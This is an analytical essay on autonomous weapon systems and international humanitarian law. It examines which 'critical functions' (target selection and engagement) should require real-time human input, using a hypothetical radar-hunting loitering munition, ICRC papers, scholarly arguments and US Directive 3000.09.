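# Critical functions of weapon systems and the requirement of real-time human input

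## Weapons that choose their own targets, and what it means to answer for them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines the term this way, and the United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard" view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* because many other states, campaign groups and scholars also hold it.

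A weapon can belong to this category without artificial intelligence or even a computer. Lundgren and Wood include landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Militaries have used all of these for decades. Lundgren and Wood think this breadth makes the definition less useful for debate. It is more helpful for a question about responsibility, because the old, simple weapons show the mechanism most clearly.

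### From activation to strike

A person activates the weapon by switching it on or launching it. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes what happens next. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature or outline of one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike without anyone first looking at the readings.

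A buried mine goes through all of these steps. Richard Moyes takes the anti-personnel mine as the plainest case in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The mine's sensor is a pressure plate resting on a spring, and its whole target profile is "weight greater than 10kg". An anti-vehicle mine carries more explosive and needs a heavier load to set it off, about 150 kg in Moyes's illustration. Designers intended the anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow sets it off just as easily.

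A target profile can only use what the sensors measure, so it is a proxy for the intended target and never matches it exactly. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may want to use it to destroy armoured vehicles, but civilian vans have hot engines too. A commander who doesn't know this can't judge what the weapon will do on a road that both use.

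Moyes also distinguishes weapons by what the user applies force to. With a rifle, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a person applies force to a "where and when", judging that the enemy is at a certain place at a certain time and sending the force there. With a sensor-triggered weapon, a person applies force to a "what". The user chooses the kind of thing to hit, and the place and time depend on what the sensors detect. The ICRC's legal analysis centres on the consequence that users of autonomous weapons do not choose the particular person or object that triggers the strike, and probably won't know which it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will come.

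How much this ignorance matters varies a great deal. Little is unknown when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles for two minutes while a sailor watches. According to the ICRC, most current use is roughly this cautious: militaries mainly direct autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the major exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armies use AI in targeting and develop weapons that search for targets.

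Some related technologies fall outside the definition. A missile is not an autonomous weapon system merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already designated. Decision-support software, which recommends targets to people but applies no force itself, is also excluded. The American definition does expressly include weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapon would go ahead if the operator did nothing.

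### A radar beside a clinic

The rest of this discussion uses one example, in which an air force sends a loitering munition to destroy the radars that direct an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. The radars are mobile, and their crews switch them on only briefly, so the attackers don't know in advance where one will be.

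In version A, the munition sends pictures and signal readings back to an operator. When a radar starts transmitting, the operator finds it on the screen, marks it and orders the attack. If the operator marks nothing, the munition circles until it runs out of power, without hitting anything.

In version B, the operator loads a target profile of the enemy's radar signals, sets a search area and a time limit, and launches the munition. It then dives on any emitter in the area that fits the profile, and the operator learns which one it attacked only afterwards, if at all.

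In both versions, the weapon hits a real enemy radar, which its crew had parked beside a clinic that morning. The explosion destroys the radar and kills patients in the clinic.

Both versions resemble existing weapons. The Harpy, a munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), works much like version B. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and attacks them. IAI's website adds that a force can launch it with no prior intelligence about the target's location. The smaller Mini Harpy comes close to version A. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists a camera alongside the radar seeker, the ability to abort an attack and try again, and a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. When IAI announced the Mini Harpy in 2019, the defence publisher Janes quoted the company's promise of operator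 control "up to the last moment".

According to its published figures, the Mini Harpy carries a 7 kg warhead, stays up for an hour and has a range of 100 km. If it flew that distance at its listed speed of 200 knots, it would arrive in about 16 minutes and have some three quarters of an hour left to wait for a signal. An hour is long enough for a radar to move or a waiting room to fill. IAI also says that half of its shots land less than one metre from the target, so the patients in the clinic are killed by the blast of an accurate hit, not by poor aim.

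The same machine can also serve as both versions. IAI advertises the Mini Harpy as both "Fully Autonomous" and man-in-the-loop, and the brochure mentions automatic search and engagement alongside the human operator. The same airframe could fly as version A in the morning and version B in the afternoon, and an inspector looking at it in a hangar might not be able to tell which it was.

### What the law asks of the attacker

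Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, bear directly on the case. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to check the target beforehand and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

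Distinction poses little difficulty here. The ICRC lists military radars as military objectives "by nature", unlike a hotel or a truck, which becomes one only while soldiers are using it. A military radar's status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, which is one reason the ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to such targets. Version B would raise a problem of distinction if the profile were loose enough to match an airport's radar. The clinic raises questions of proportionality and precautions, which depend on who and what is near the target at the moment of the strike. A profile of radar signals contains no information about that.

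The operator makes the legal judgement at a different moment in each version. In version A, the operator can weigh this radar against this clinic, assuming the screen shows the clinic and there is time to look. In version B, the operator has to do the weighing before launch, for every strike the munition might make anywhere in the search area until the time runs out. The ICRC reads version B this way because it holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but its reason is strong. Only humans can make the assessments the law requires, and no human has to make them after activation.

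When a force attacks several radars to break an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the attacker may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole operation, which makes some civilian harm easier to justify. But the ICRC also holds that the rule on precautions may require the attacker to use a weapon that lets a human intervene before the strike, if this is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. An air force that had version A available might therefore have to explain why it launched version B.

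The ICRC's paper does not address to whom this would have to be explained, or with what consequences, and it places the problem of holding users to account outside its scope.

### Causing, answering, being to blame, being liable

Saying that somebody "is responsible" for the deaths in the clinic can mean several things, and people arguing about autonomous weapons often switch from one meaning to another.

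They may mean only that the person caused the deaths, which is easy to establish but settles little. The operator caused them in both versions by launching the munition. The engineers who built it and the radar crew who parked beside a clinic also caused them, in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect an explosion, they still caused it, but their moral responsibility for the result, or at least their blameworthiness, is in doubt.

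Answerability is something more. A person is answerable for an act if others can fairly ask that person for reasons and expect a justification. Philosophers use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Shoemaker ties it to an agent's evaluative judgments and makes it one of three forms of responsibility, while Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use it for a more general account of being responsible. The definition above is enough for the clinic case. In version A, relatives of the dead can ask the operator why that radar, with that building next to it, was worth hitting. In version B, they can ask why anyone launched such a weapon over a district with clinics in it, which is a fair and serious question. But the operator can't give them a reason why the munition struck that radar rather than another, because the operator didn't choose it.

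A person can be answerable for a strike and still have a good answer. Suppose the radar was guiding missiles at a transport aircraft full of people, and the operator had grounds to think the clinic was empty. The operator still owes an account of the strike, but it may be good enough that nobody should blame them. People are blameworthy only if they did wrong and lack an adequate excuse. The most common excuse is ignorance, and how far it excuses is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates two debates, one about whether blame requires awareness that one is doing wrong, the other about whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them. Both questions are hard to settle in Version B, because the operator didn't know about the clinic but did know that the weapon would strike without anyone finding out what stood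 beside the target. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when a person accepts it in advance, though it may still be some excuse.

Legal liability, finally, is exposure under the law to punishment or an order to pay compensation. *Responsibility, Moral and Legal*, an encyclopedia entry, finds little justification for the philosopher F. H. Bradley's claim that responsibility and liability to punishment need not be separated for practical purposes. In the clinic example, an operator might deserve severe blame but never face a court, because no court has jurisdiction or because the evidence burned with the munition. The law can also make someone pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

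### The proposal

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that the states party to this treaty have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under this principle, the munition can't be held responsible for the clinic. But the principle doesn't specify which human should be, or what that person must have done to be responsible.

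One proposal tries to supply the missing part through the design of the weapon. It requires that the weapon be unable to perform certain "critical functions" without real-time human input, meaning a human act, during the operation, directed at a particular target or attack. The phrase "critical functions" has been in use at the ICRC since at least 2014 and usually means the selection and engagement of targets, where engagement is the application of force, including the step that triggers it. Version A would satisfy the requirement, but version B would not. *Warfare* (2026) contrasts weapons that do not work at all without human engagement, like a single-action pistol, with weapons that run partly by themselves while a human stands ready to intervene. The proposal would require the munition to resemble the first kind.

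Some people who want humans involved ask for less than this. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), some insist on human control so that responsibility can be assigned, but there is growing agreement that people can exercise the necessary judgement before deployment. On that view, version B could be acceptable if someone chose the profile, the area and the hour carefully enough. No treaty settles the question. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that a review conference of the Convention in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

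The merit of the stricter proposal depends on whether anyone can identify the critical functions well enough to build a weapon around them or write them into a rule. Small changes to versions A and B make them hard to tell apart. Suppose the software in version A sifts forty signals and puts a single box on the screen for the operator to click, while the user of version B knows that only one radar is working in the district and draws the search area tightly around it. It is no longer obvious in which of these cases the human selected the target.

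The other question is whether requiring human input for those functions keeps the user answerable for what the weapon does. Some philosophers fear that weapons like version B open a responsibility gap, in which a weapon does serious wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Version A at least puts a person at the point of decision. But an operator with four seconds, a blurred picture and a box already drawn around the radar may be able to say little more about the clinic than an operator who launched version B and then left.

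## Which functions of a weapon are called critical, and why

Armed forces call the chain of actions that ends in a strike a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The table splits the flight of the munition in version B, which hunts radars without an operator, into eight steps.

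| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Search area, position, remaining power | A flight path over the district |
| Search | Flight path, list of radio frequencies | The ground and frequencies the receiver covers at each moment |
| Detection | Radio energy reaching the antenna | A report that something is transmitting |
| Tracking | Repeated detections | An estimate of where the emitter is |
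| Identification | Features of the signal, the target profile | A label, such as "missile radar", "airport radar" or "unknown" |
| Selection | The labelled emitters | One emitter to attack, or none |
| Engagement | The emitter's position and a trigger | The dive and the explosion |
| Damage assessment | Pictures or signals after the explosion | A finding that the radar is dead or still working |

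In version B, software performs everything from movement to engagement. The munition destroys itself, so someone else has to assess the damage, perhaps by listening for whether the radar has stopped transmitting. In version A, software still flies the aircraft and detects signals, but the operator identifies the radar, selects it and orders the attack. CNAS also lists finer tasks, such as drawing an operator's attention to a possible target, putting selected targets in order and timing the shot. Older weapons combine these steps. In a landmine, one movement of a spring serves as detection, identification, selection and engagement.

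### How the ICRC settled on selection and attack

When the ICRC first raised concerns about these weapons in 2011, it sorted them by sophistication. It called a weapon automated if it detected a particular type of target and then fired, and autonomous if it could learn or adapt to its surroundings. A "truly autonomous" weapon would need artificial intelligence capable of applying IHL. Under that scheme, the munition in version B would have counted only as automated.

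The ICRC took a different approach in March 2014, when it brought officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts to Geneva. For that meeting it defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A background paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) explains why. Writers on military robots often placed them on a scale from remote-controlled through automated to autonomous, but one machine can belong at several points on that scale. The armed drones of the time could take off, land and navigate largely by themselves, while a person chose every target and fired, so neither "remote-controlled" nor "autonomous" described the whole machine. The paper also found no clear line between automated and autonomous weapons, since both select and attack targets within limits that humans have programmed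 and differ only in how much freedom the programming leaves.

A second meeting followed in March 2016 at Versoix, near Geneva, with 20 states and 14 experts. The working definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as "select", and using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying as "attack". Selection is so broad here that even version A automates part of it, because the receiver finds the signal by itself. Version A falls outside the definition only because a weapon has to both select and attack without human intervention to meet it. The Sentry Tech, an Israeli sentry gun that the 2016 meeting discussed, falls outside for the same reason, since its sensors detect and identify people but a distant operator has to launch the attack. The ICRC's more recent wording is "select and engage", though some states would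 name identification separately.

The ICRC's papers give three main reasons for singling out these functions. The most important is that the functions determine who gets hurt. How much of the work a machine does is a poor guide to this. One speaker in 2016 said that fixed missile-defence systems run autonomously 95% of the time, and that human intervention at specific points in the remaining time helps keep the use of force under control.

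These are also the functions that international humanitarian law (IHL) governs. Its rules of distinction and proportionality concern what an attack hits and what it does to the people nearby, not how a drone lands or refuels. In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, a 2022 law-journal article, Hayir places questions of compliance in the "interaction between the weapon systems and the targets". Switzerland has defined autonomous weapons as systems that can partly or fully take over from a human tasks that IHL governs.

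Finally, simple machines can perform these functions. The American CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, was anchored in deep water and used sonar to detect submarines. When it detected a hostile one, it released a torpedo without further human action. A speaker on robotics at the 2016 meeting said it was a misconception that machines need sophisticated, human-like AI to take decisions. A definition limited to weapons with advanced AI would leave out weapons that already raise the ICRC's questions about whether the weapon can be used lawfully, whether anyone can be held responsible when something goes wrong, and whether it is ethically acceptable for a weapon to select and attack targets independently.

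Some participants in 2016 thought the definition too broad for regulation because it includes weapons that states already use and regard as lawful. The ICRC answered that it wanted to define a field for study and was not proposing a ban. That answer is good for a study but less helpful to anyone who wants to turn the list of functions into a design requirement, since a ship's defensive gun that shoots down missiles on its own would violate that requirement.

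### A test, and how the steps fare

If the critical functions are the ones that determine who gets hurt, we can identify them by changing one function's output, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the weapon now strikes someone or something different.

Identification is clearly a critical function, because if the software labels an airport's radar as a missile radar, the munition dives on the airport. Identification matters just as much when a person does it. CNAS cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible, and that human operators made most of those mistakes.

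Detection passes too, because version B can't attack a radar that its receiver never picks up. Tracking passes because a track that jumps from one emitter to its neighbour redirects the warhead to that neighbour. Selection passes almost by definition. If three radars fit the profile, picking the second instead of the first changes which crew dies, and may change whether the warhead lands next to a clinic.

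Engagement involves deciding when to strike as well as whether to strike. A strike may destroy the same radar at six in the morning or at ten, but a nearby waiting room that is empty at six is full by ten. The test therefore has to cover everyone the strike harms, not only its target.

Damage assessment after one strike can be part of how the target of the next is chosen. If software wrongly reports that a bombed radar is still working, the air force may send a second munition to a place where rescuers are now digging.

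Movement and search are harder to classify. In version A, a different flight path only changes what the operator sees. In version B, the munition dives on the first signal that fits, so whether it flies over the northern or southern half of the district first may determine which radar it finds. If the test is taken literally, the autopilot is therefore a critical function in version B.

The United States developed a loitering weapon called LOCAAS to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or search a larger area if the targets were closer, because it would arrive with more fuel. According to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

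Hayir nevertheless says that movement is not critical, because it only precedes the encounter between weapon and target. That conclusion seems hasty for version B.

It also has an odd result, because Hayir takes a grouping of functions from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that counts homing, or following a specified target, as movement, even though homing clearly affects what a weapon hits.

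A narrower test would be better, under which a function is critical if its output sorts possible targets, marking one for attack and passing over another. An ordinary autopilot changes which radars come within reach, but it doesn't sort them. The natural way to control reach is to limit the area and duration of the search, as the ICRC already recommends. A route planner that steers towards places where radars are likely to be is sorting targets, so it counts as a critical function.

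Even the wider test doesn't cover every harm. A speaker at the 2016 meeting imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it could attack but complete freedom to choose its route. It could do a lot of damage by driving through a village, even without attacking anyone. The speaker suggested programming limits on its route, which are unrelated to the critical functions.

### Fuses and target profiles

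A fuse sets off the warhead. On an ordinary bomb it may respond only to impact, without distinguishing between targets, while on a landmine it is the whole targeting system. The ICRC includes the fuse, along with the target profile, the sensor and the software, among the parts whose performance determines whether an autonomous weapon hits what it should.

The munition's fuse is an intermediate case. Suppose the munition can explode on contact with the antenna or a few metres above it, and the higher burst throws fragments through the clinic's windows. The fuse setting then affects who is killed, even though the target is the same. The narrower test doesn't cover the setting, because it doesn't select a target. It is better to treat the setting as a precaution that a person can decide on before launch, unless software adjusts it in flight according to what it detects nearby.

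The target profile is a harder case. Nothing has a greater effect on what version B attacks, but writing the profile is not a function of the munition. People write it beforehand, sometimes years beforehand. CAPTOR's designers, for example, programmed it to ignore surface ships, including fishing boats, before anyone laid a mine. A requirement of real-time human input would not affect that decision, so it has to be covered by other rules, such as the ICRC's proposed limits on the types of target that autonomous weapons may attack.

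That division of labour works only while people write the profiles, which is the most critical function. At the 2016 meeting, a speaker described research on recognition software that would take over this function by learning new targets in real time and adding them to the weapon's library, though the technical obstacles were then large.

### Defining by function, by human involvement or by sophistication

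One of the two approaches that Hayir compares with the ICRC's classifies weapons by human involvement. A weapon with a human "in the loop" stops and waits for a person to act. With a human "on the loop", it continues while a person watches and can intervene, and with a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after activation. Human Rights Watch has used these categories in its campaign for a ban. Their advantage is that they focus directly on the person's role. Merel Ekelhof of VU University Amsterdam, who spoke at the 2016 meeting, thought people could relate to the role of an operator or supervisor more easily than to something as debatable as autonomy. Hayir objects that a single weapon can fall into more than one category, for instance if it lands by itself but waits for an order to fire.

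The other approach classifies weapons by technical sophistication, usually as automatic, automated or autonomous. Britain used an especially demanding definition, under which an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". There is a case for this approach because machines that adapt are harder to predict than those that follow fixed rules, and governments may accept regulation more readily if it exempts their existing air defences.

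But engineers and lawyers don't agree on where the lines are. Some call an anti-vehicle mine automatic and others call it automated. Hayir doubts that the distinction serves any legal purpose once a machine selects targets. In 2016 John Stroud-Turp, a British officer, thought it extremely unlikely that any system would ever meet his government's definition. A rule based on that definition would have covered almost no weapons, and certainly not the Harpy. Progress in AI has made his forecast less certain, but inspectors would still have no agreed way to check whether a weapon "understands" an order.

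Looking at functions avoids both problems, because an inspector can examine what the weapon does at each step without deciding how intelligent it is. Hayir concedes that this leaves open how much human control has to be missing. Russia raised a similar objection in 2018, arguing that attempts to set universal parameters for critical functions could "hardly give practical results".

The approaches are also less separate than Hayir suggests. Hayir classifies the American definition as based on human involvement and the ICRC's as based on function, although both specify functions that are performed without human involvement. The ICRC told the 2016 meeting that its definition was based on the role of the human. An inspector can use the list of functions to decide where in the weapon to look for human involvement.

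Hayir also proposes a different test, under which a function is critical if making it autonomous creates a substantial likelihood of breaking IHL. Hayir applies this test to five groups of functions from SIPRI's study of 381 weapon systems. Targeting is critical, while movement and "health management", which includes refuelling and self-repair, are not. Intelligence functions are critical in some cases. Cooperation between machines doesn't yet count as a separate critical function, but it might if machines began to reach joint decisions that people couldn't follow.

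The test gives mostly sensible results but is awkward to use, because how likely a function is to lead to a breach of the law depends on where the weapon is used. A Phalanx gun defending a warship on the open sea is unlikely to harm civilians, yet Hayir counts its targeting functions as critical and insists that defining a weapon is separate from judging whether its use is lawful. Asking who or what the weapon strikes makes it easier to keep the two separate.

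Hayir's case study applies a definition by function to the Kargu, a small Turkish loitering munition that a United Nations panel linked to an autonomous attack in Libya. Its maker, STM, says that an operator fully controls precision strikes, but one of its promotional videos advertises both autonomous and manual modes. Hayir concludes that the Kargu is an autonomous weapon system whichever mode its users chose in Libya. The proposal for real-time input also focuses on capability. It would require that a weapon be *unable* to perform critical functions alone, so an operator's promise to leave the autonomous mode off wouldn't be enough.

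### Lock-on, decision support and choices made earlier

The ICRC does not count locking on to a target a person has already chosen as a critical function. This matters for version A, where the munition flies its final dive by itself. If that counted as a critical function, version A and a great many guided missiles would fail the proposal. The ICRC's 2014 paper explains that a munition guided to a pre-selected target can't actively select an alternative. If its seeker slips and it hits a nearby truck, it has failed to carry out the operator's choice but has not made its own. According to a footnote, heat-seeking munitions may have a crude ability to select between types of target, so the distinction is not entirely clear-cut.

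The ICRC's 2026 paper excludes decision-support systems without much argument. It seems to do so because a person still has to act on their output, such as a ranked list of radars, before anyone is killed.

Ranking is still hard to dismiss as uncritical. Suppose software at headquarters scores forty suspected radar sites, and a commander sends munitions to the top five. If the scores change, the commander strikes different sites. The software is sorting targets, so it meets even the narrower test. Hayir takes a similar view, and would treat intelligence functions such as threat assessment as critical when they form an integral part of engaging a target. Because decision support can have this much influence, the case for leaving it out of the definition has to be that a person still decides whether to strike, and that a rule about the design of weapons is a poor tool for governing software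 on an office computer. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) extends its concerns about machine learning in weapons to decision-support systems for targeting.

A broader objection is that the list of critical functions concentrates on the last few minutes of a long process. Ekelhof made this point with NATO's targeting cycle, which has six phases. Commanders set objectives, then staff develop and prioritise targets, analyse the available weapons and match them to the targets. The assigned unit plans in more detail and carries out the attack, and the last phase is an assessment of the result. The unit launches a Harpy only in the fifth phase. By then people have gathered intelligence, chosen the weapon and set the limits on its use. Ekelhof concluded that humans can remain in control of such a weapon through this process, even though they don't directly control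 which targets it selects.

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues the opposite in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. She says human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control at the point of use, because the law requires judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack. The clinic example supports this, since careful planning on Monday would not have stopped the radar crew from parking there on Thursday morning. But good planning could have done more than Defina's wording allows. These patients would have lived if the planners had kept the search area well away from every clinic on the map. That precaution would not have protected people queuing at a water truck, because the truck wouldn't have been on the map.

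Defina's reply is weaker when software has made the earlier choices. If software has already ranked the sites and chosen the district, the operator in version A may have very little left to choose. Another speaker in 2016 warned that humans risked delegating the decision to kill if machines took over too many tasks across the targeting process, and Ekelhof also took the possibility of a machine-dominated process seriously. Defina urges "extreme caution" about AI in decision support as well as in weapons, and so accepts that the danger extends beyond the weapon.

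## What counts as selecting a target

Ekelhof and Defina disagree about who controls a strike partly because people use "select" for very different choices, such as a planner putting air-defence radars on a list or an operator marking one signal on a screen.

The planner has chosen a kind of target, such as any radar of a certain model, while the operator has chosen an individual object, such as the radar beside the clinic. A person can also choose something between the two, a bounded group such as the six vehicles now driving in a column along the coast road. Choosing a kind leaves open which groups and individuals the weapon will hit, and choosing a group leaves open which of its members the weapon will hit.

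Suppose 500 transmitters are working in the region when the air force launches version B. The target profile rules out 480 of them, including the airport's radar, and the search area rules out another 17. Three radars remain, and the munition dives on one. Human decisions ruled out 497 of the 499 transmitters that were not hit, so it seems wrong to say that the machine selected the target by itself. But no person took the last step, which determined which of the three radar crews was hit and whether the patients next door to one of them were put in danger.

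Asking a person "Which one?" just before the strike can show the level at which they selected the target. The operator in version A can point to a specific radar. A commander who has ordered an attack on the column can point to the column but not to a specific vehicle in it. The operator in version B can only repeat the description.

### Selection as a long process of narrowing

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper, Sari (2026) starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose between alternatives according to some criteria. In the NATO targeting cycle that Ekelhof described, people do this repeatedly. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the sets of targets that staff may work on. Intelligence staff find candidates and build a file on each, and others check the quality of the sources. A validation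 review then considers whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. The commander ranks the remaining targets and approves a list for attack. Before firing, the unit has to confirm that what it is about to attack is the listed target, which NATO calls positive identification. If a target is found too late for the full process, staff go through a shorter, faster version.

In principle a weapon could take over the whole process. Sari thinks this unrealistic for now, because a munition has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, and even headquarters have automated only separate tasks. At the other extreme, a missile that flies to coordinates someone has already chosen selects nothing. Sari is interested in weapons between these extremes, where people choose a category of target and the weapon finds and attacks a member of it.

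Sari also distinguishes working out what something is (identification) from committing to attack it rather than something else (selection in a narrow sense). People do some of both before launch and the machine does some of both afterwards, so even the Harpy fully automates neither. Sari concludes that it is a mistake to treat identification and selection as self-contained functions that a rule could assign entirely to a human or a machine. A definition should refer to selecting and engaging, with identification as part of selecting, and the argument should then be about who performs which task.

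This describes military practice well, but it doesn't establish how much of the narrowing a person has to do. Sari looks to the law for an answer.

### Why the law cares about the individual target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the specific object under attack, not the category it belongs to. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that the shape in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned in the same way when it tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The defence could not rely on a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence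 about the specific target and found none.

Sari divides the duty into four parts. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirms that this is the object the force will hit. Sari calls the last part individuation. In version B, the operator can do the legal part before launch by establishing that enemy radars of this type are lawful targets. But individuation has, in Sari's words, "at that point, no object", because nobody has yet found a particular radar. The munition does this part when it matches a signal to its library and dives, so the operator can't complete the duty at activation.

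How much this leaves to the machine depends on the weapon. Sari considers the Harpy's share modest because the weapon recognises a radar by the emission that makes it a target, strikes at once, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. This slightly understates the Harpy's share, since a signal reveals the model of a radar but not its owner, and opposing armies sometimes use the same model. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have both operated the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system.

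Sari's second case is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that compares camera images with learned pictures of a target type. In its standard use, the pilot picks the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. According to Rafael, the customer's rules determine whether a bomb that can't find its assigned target may attack something else. Sari then imagines a more independent version, which searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them. This version relies on visual features that are usually, but not always, found on military vehicles, so its attacks depend much more on the machine's judgement.

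Sari therefore disagrees with the ICRC's view that only humans can make the legal assessments, and that they must do so before the weapon is activated. Sari replies that one part of verification can't happen before activation. If machines may not do that part either, every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't believe. Sari would therefore drop the rule against delegating legal assessments to machines. The treaty places the duty on people but doesn't specify what instruments they may use to fulfil it. Other things being equal, people must still do the checking themselves where this is feasible and more reliable than using a machine, but not where the delay would destroy the military advantage.

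The ICRC can answer this dilemma. Sari accepts that the duty is to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. An operator who sends version B over an empty desert, where intelligence has found only enemy radars, has arguably done everything feasible before launch. Sari would say that the munition still has to establish that a given emitter is a radar. But one could call that a measurement the operator relies on, as a gunner relies on a rangefinder, so the dispute is partly about what to call the same event.

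Proportionality is a more serious problem, since it can't be reduced to a measurement. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage until there is an actual target, and sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which takes time. The weapon can do the weighing itself, though Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI isn't yet good enough. Or designers can program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last method wouldn't work for Version B if it sensed only radio signals, because it couldn't detect a clinic, which doesn't transmit like a radar. Version B would then be safe only in places without clinics, and the ICRC's limits on area and duration lead to much the same restriction.

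### Where the American rules draw the line

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, mainly distinguishes a specific group of targets from a type of target. It defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. The directive expressly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank from this definition of a group.

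The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depend on what counts as selecting a target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Version A is therefore semi-autonomous and version B is autonomous, even if someone wrote version B's profile carefully. The draft text in the United Nations talks makes a similar exception for weapons whose users determine the specific target or group.

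The directive still allows semi-autonomous weapons to act on their own in finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, prioritizing selected targets, deciding when to fire and homing in. Letting a loitering weapon decide when to fire can change who is near the target when it strikes.

The directive sets no limit on how large or scattered a group can be. It also doesn't specify what happens to the operator's selection if an ambulance joins the column after the launch, so that the column the weapon finds at twenty past nine is different from the one the operator selected at nine.

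The directive does not require a human to approve each engagement. Its central rule is that designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. Even officers have misread this rule. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said department policy required a human to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called Pelini "simply wrong" about the version then in force. The 2023 version does not require a human to authorise each engagement either.

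The directive mostly requires testing, training and paperwork. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and its controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended, or stop or prompt for more input. Lawyers must review it. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approval, so an American air force programme couldn't avoid it by promising to use the Mini Harpy only with an operator.

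Supervised weapons don't need the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other objects and don't target people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt from the review. The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that it doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

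The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, leaving the core definition largely unchanged. The 2012 wording, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, has "a human operator" where the 2023 text has "an operator". The change has little effect because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in July that the definitions needed tightening because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

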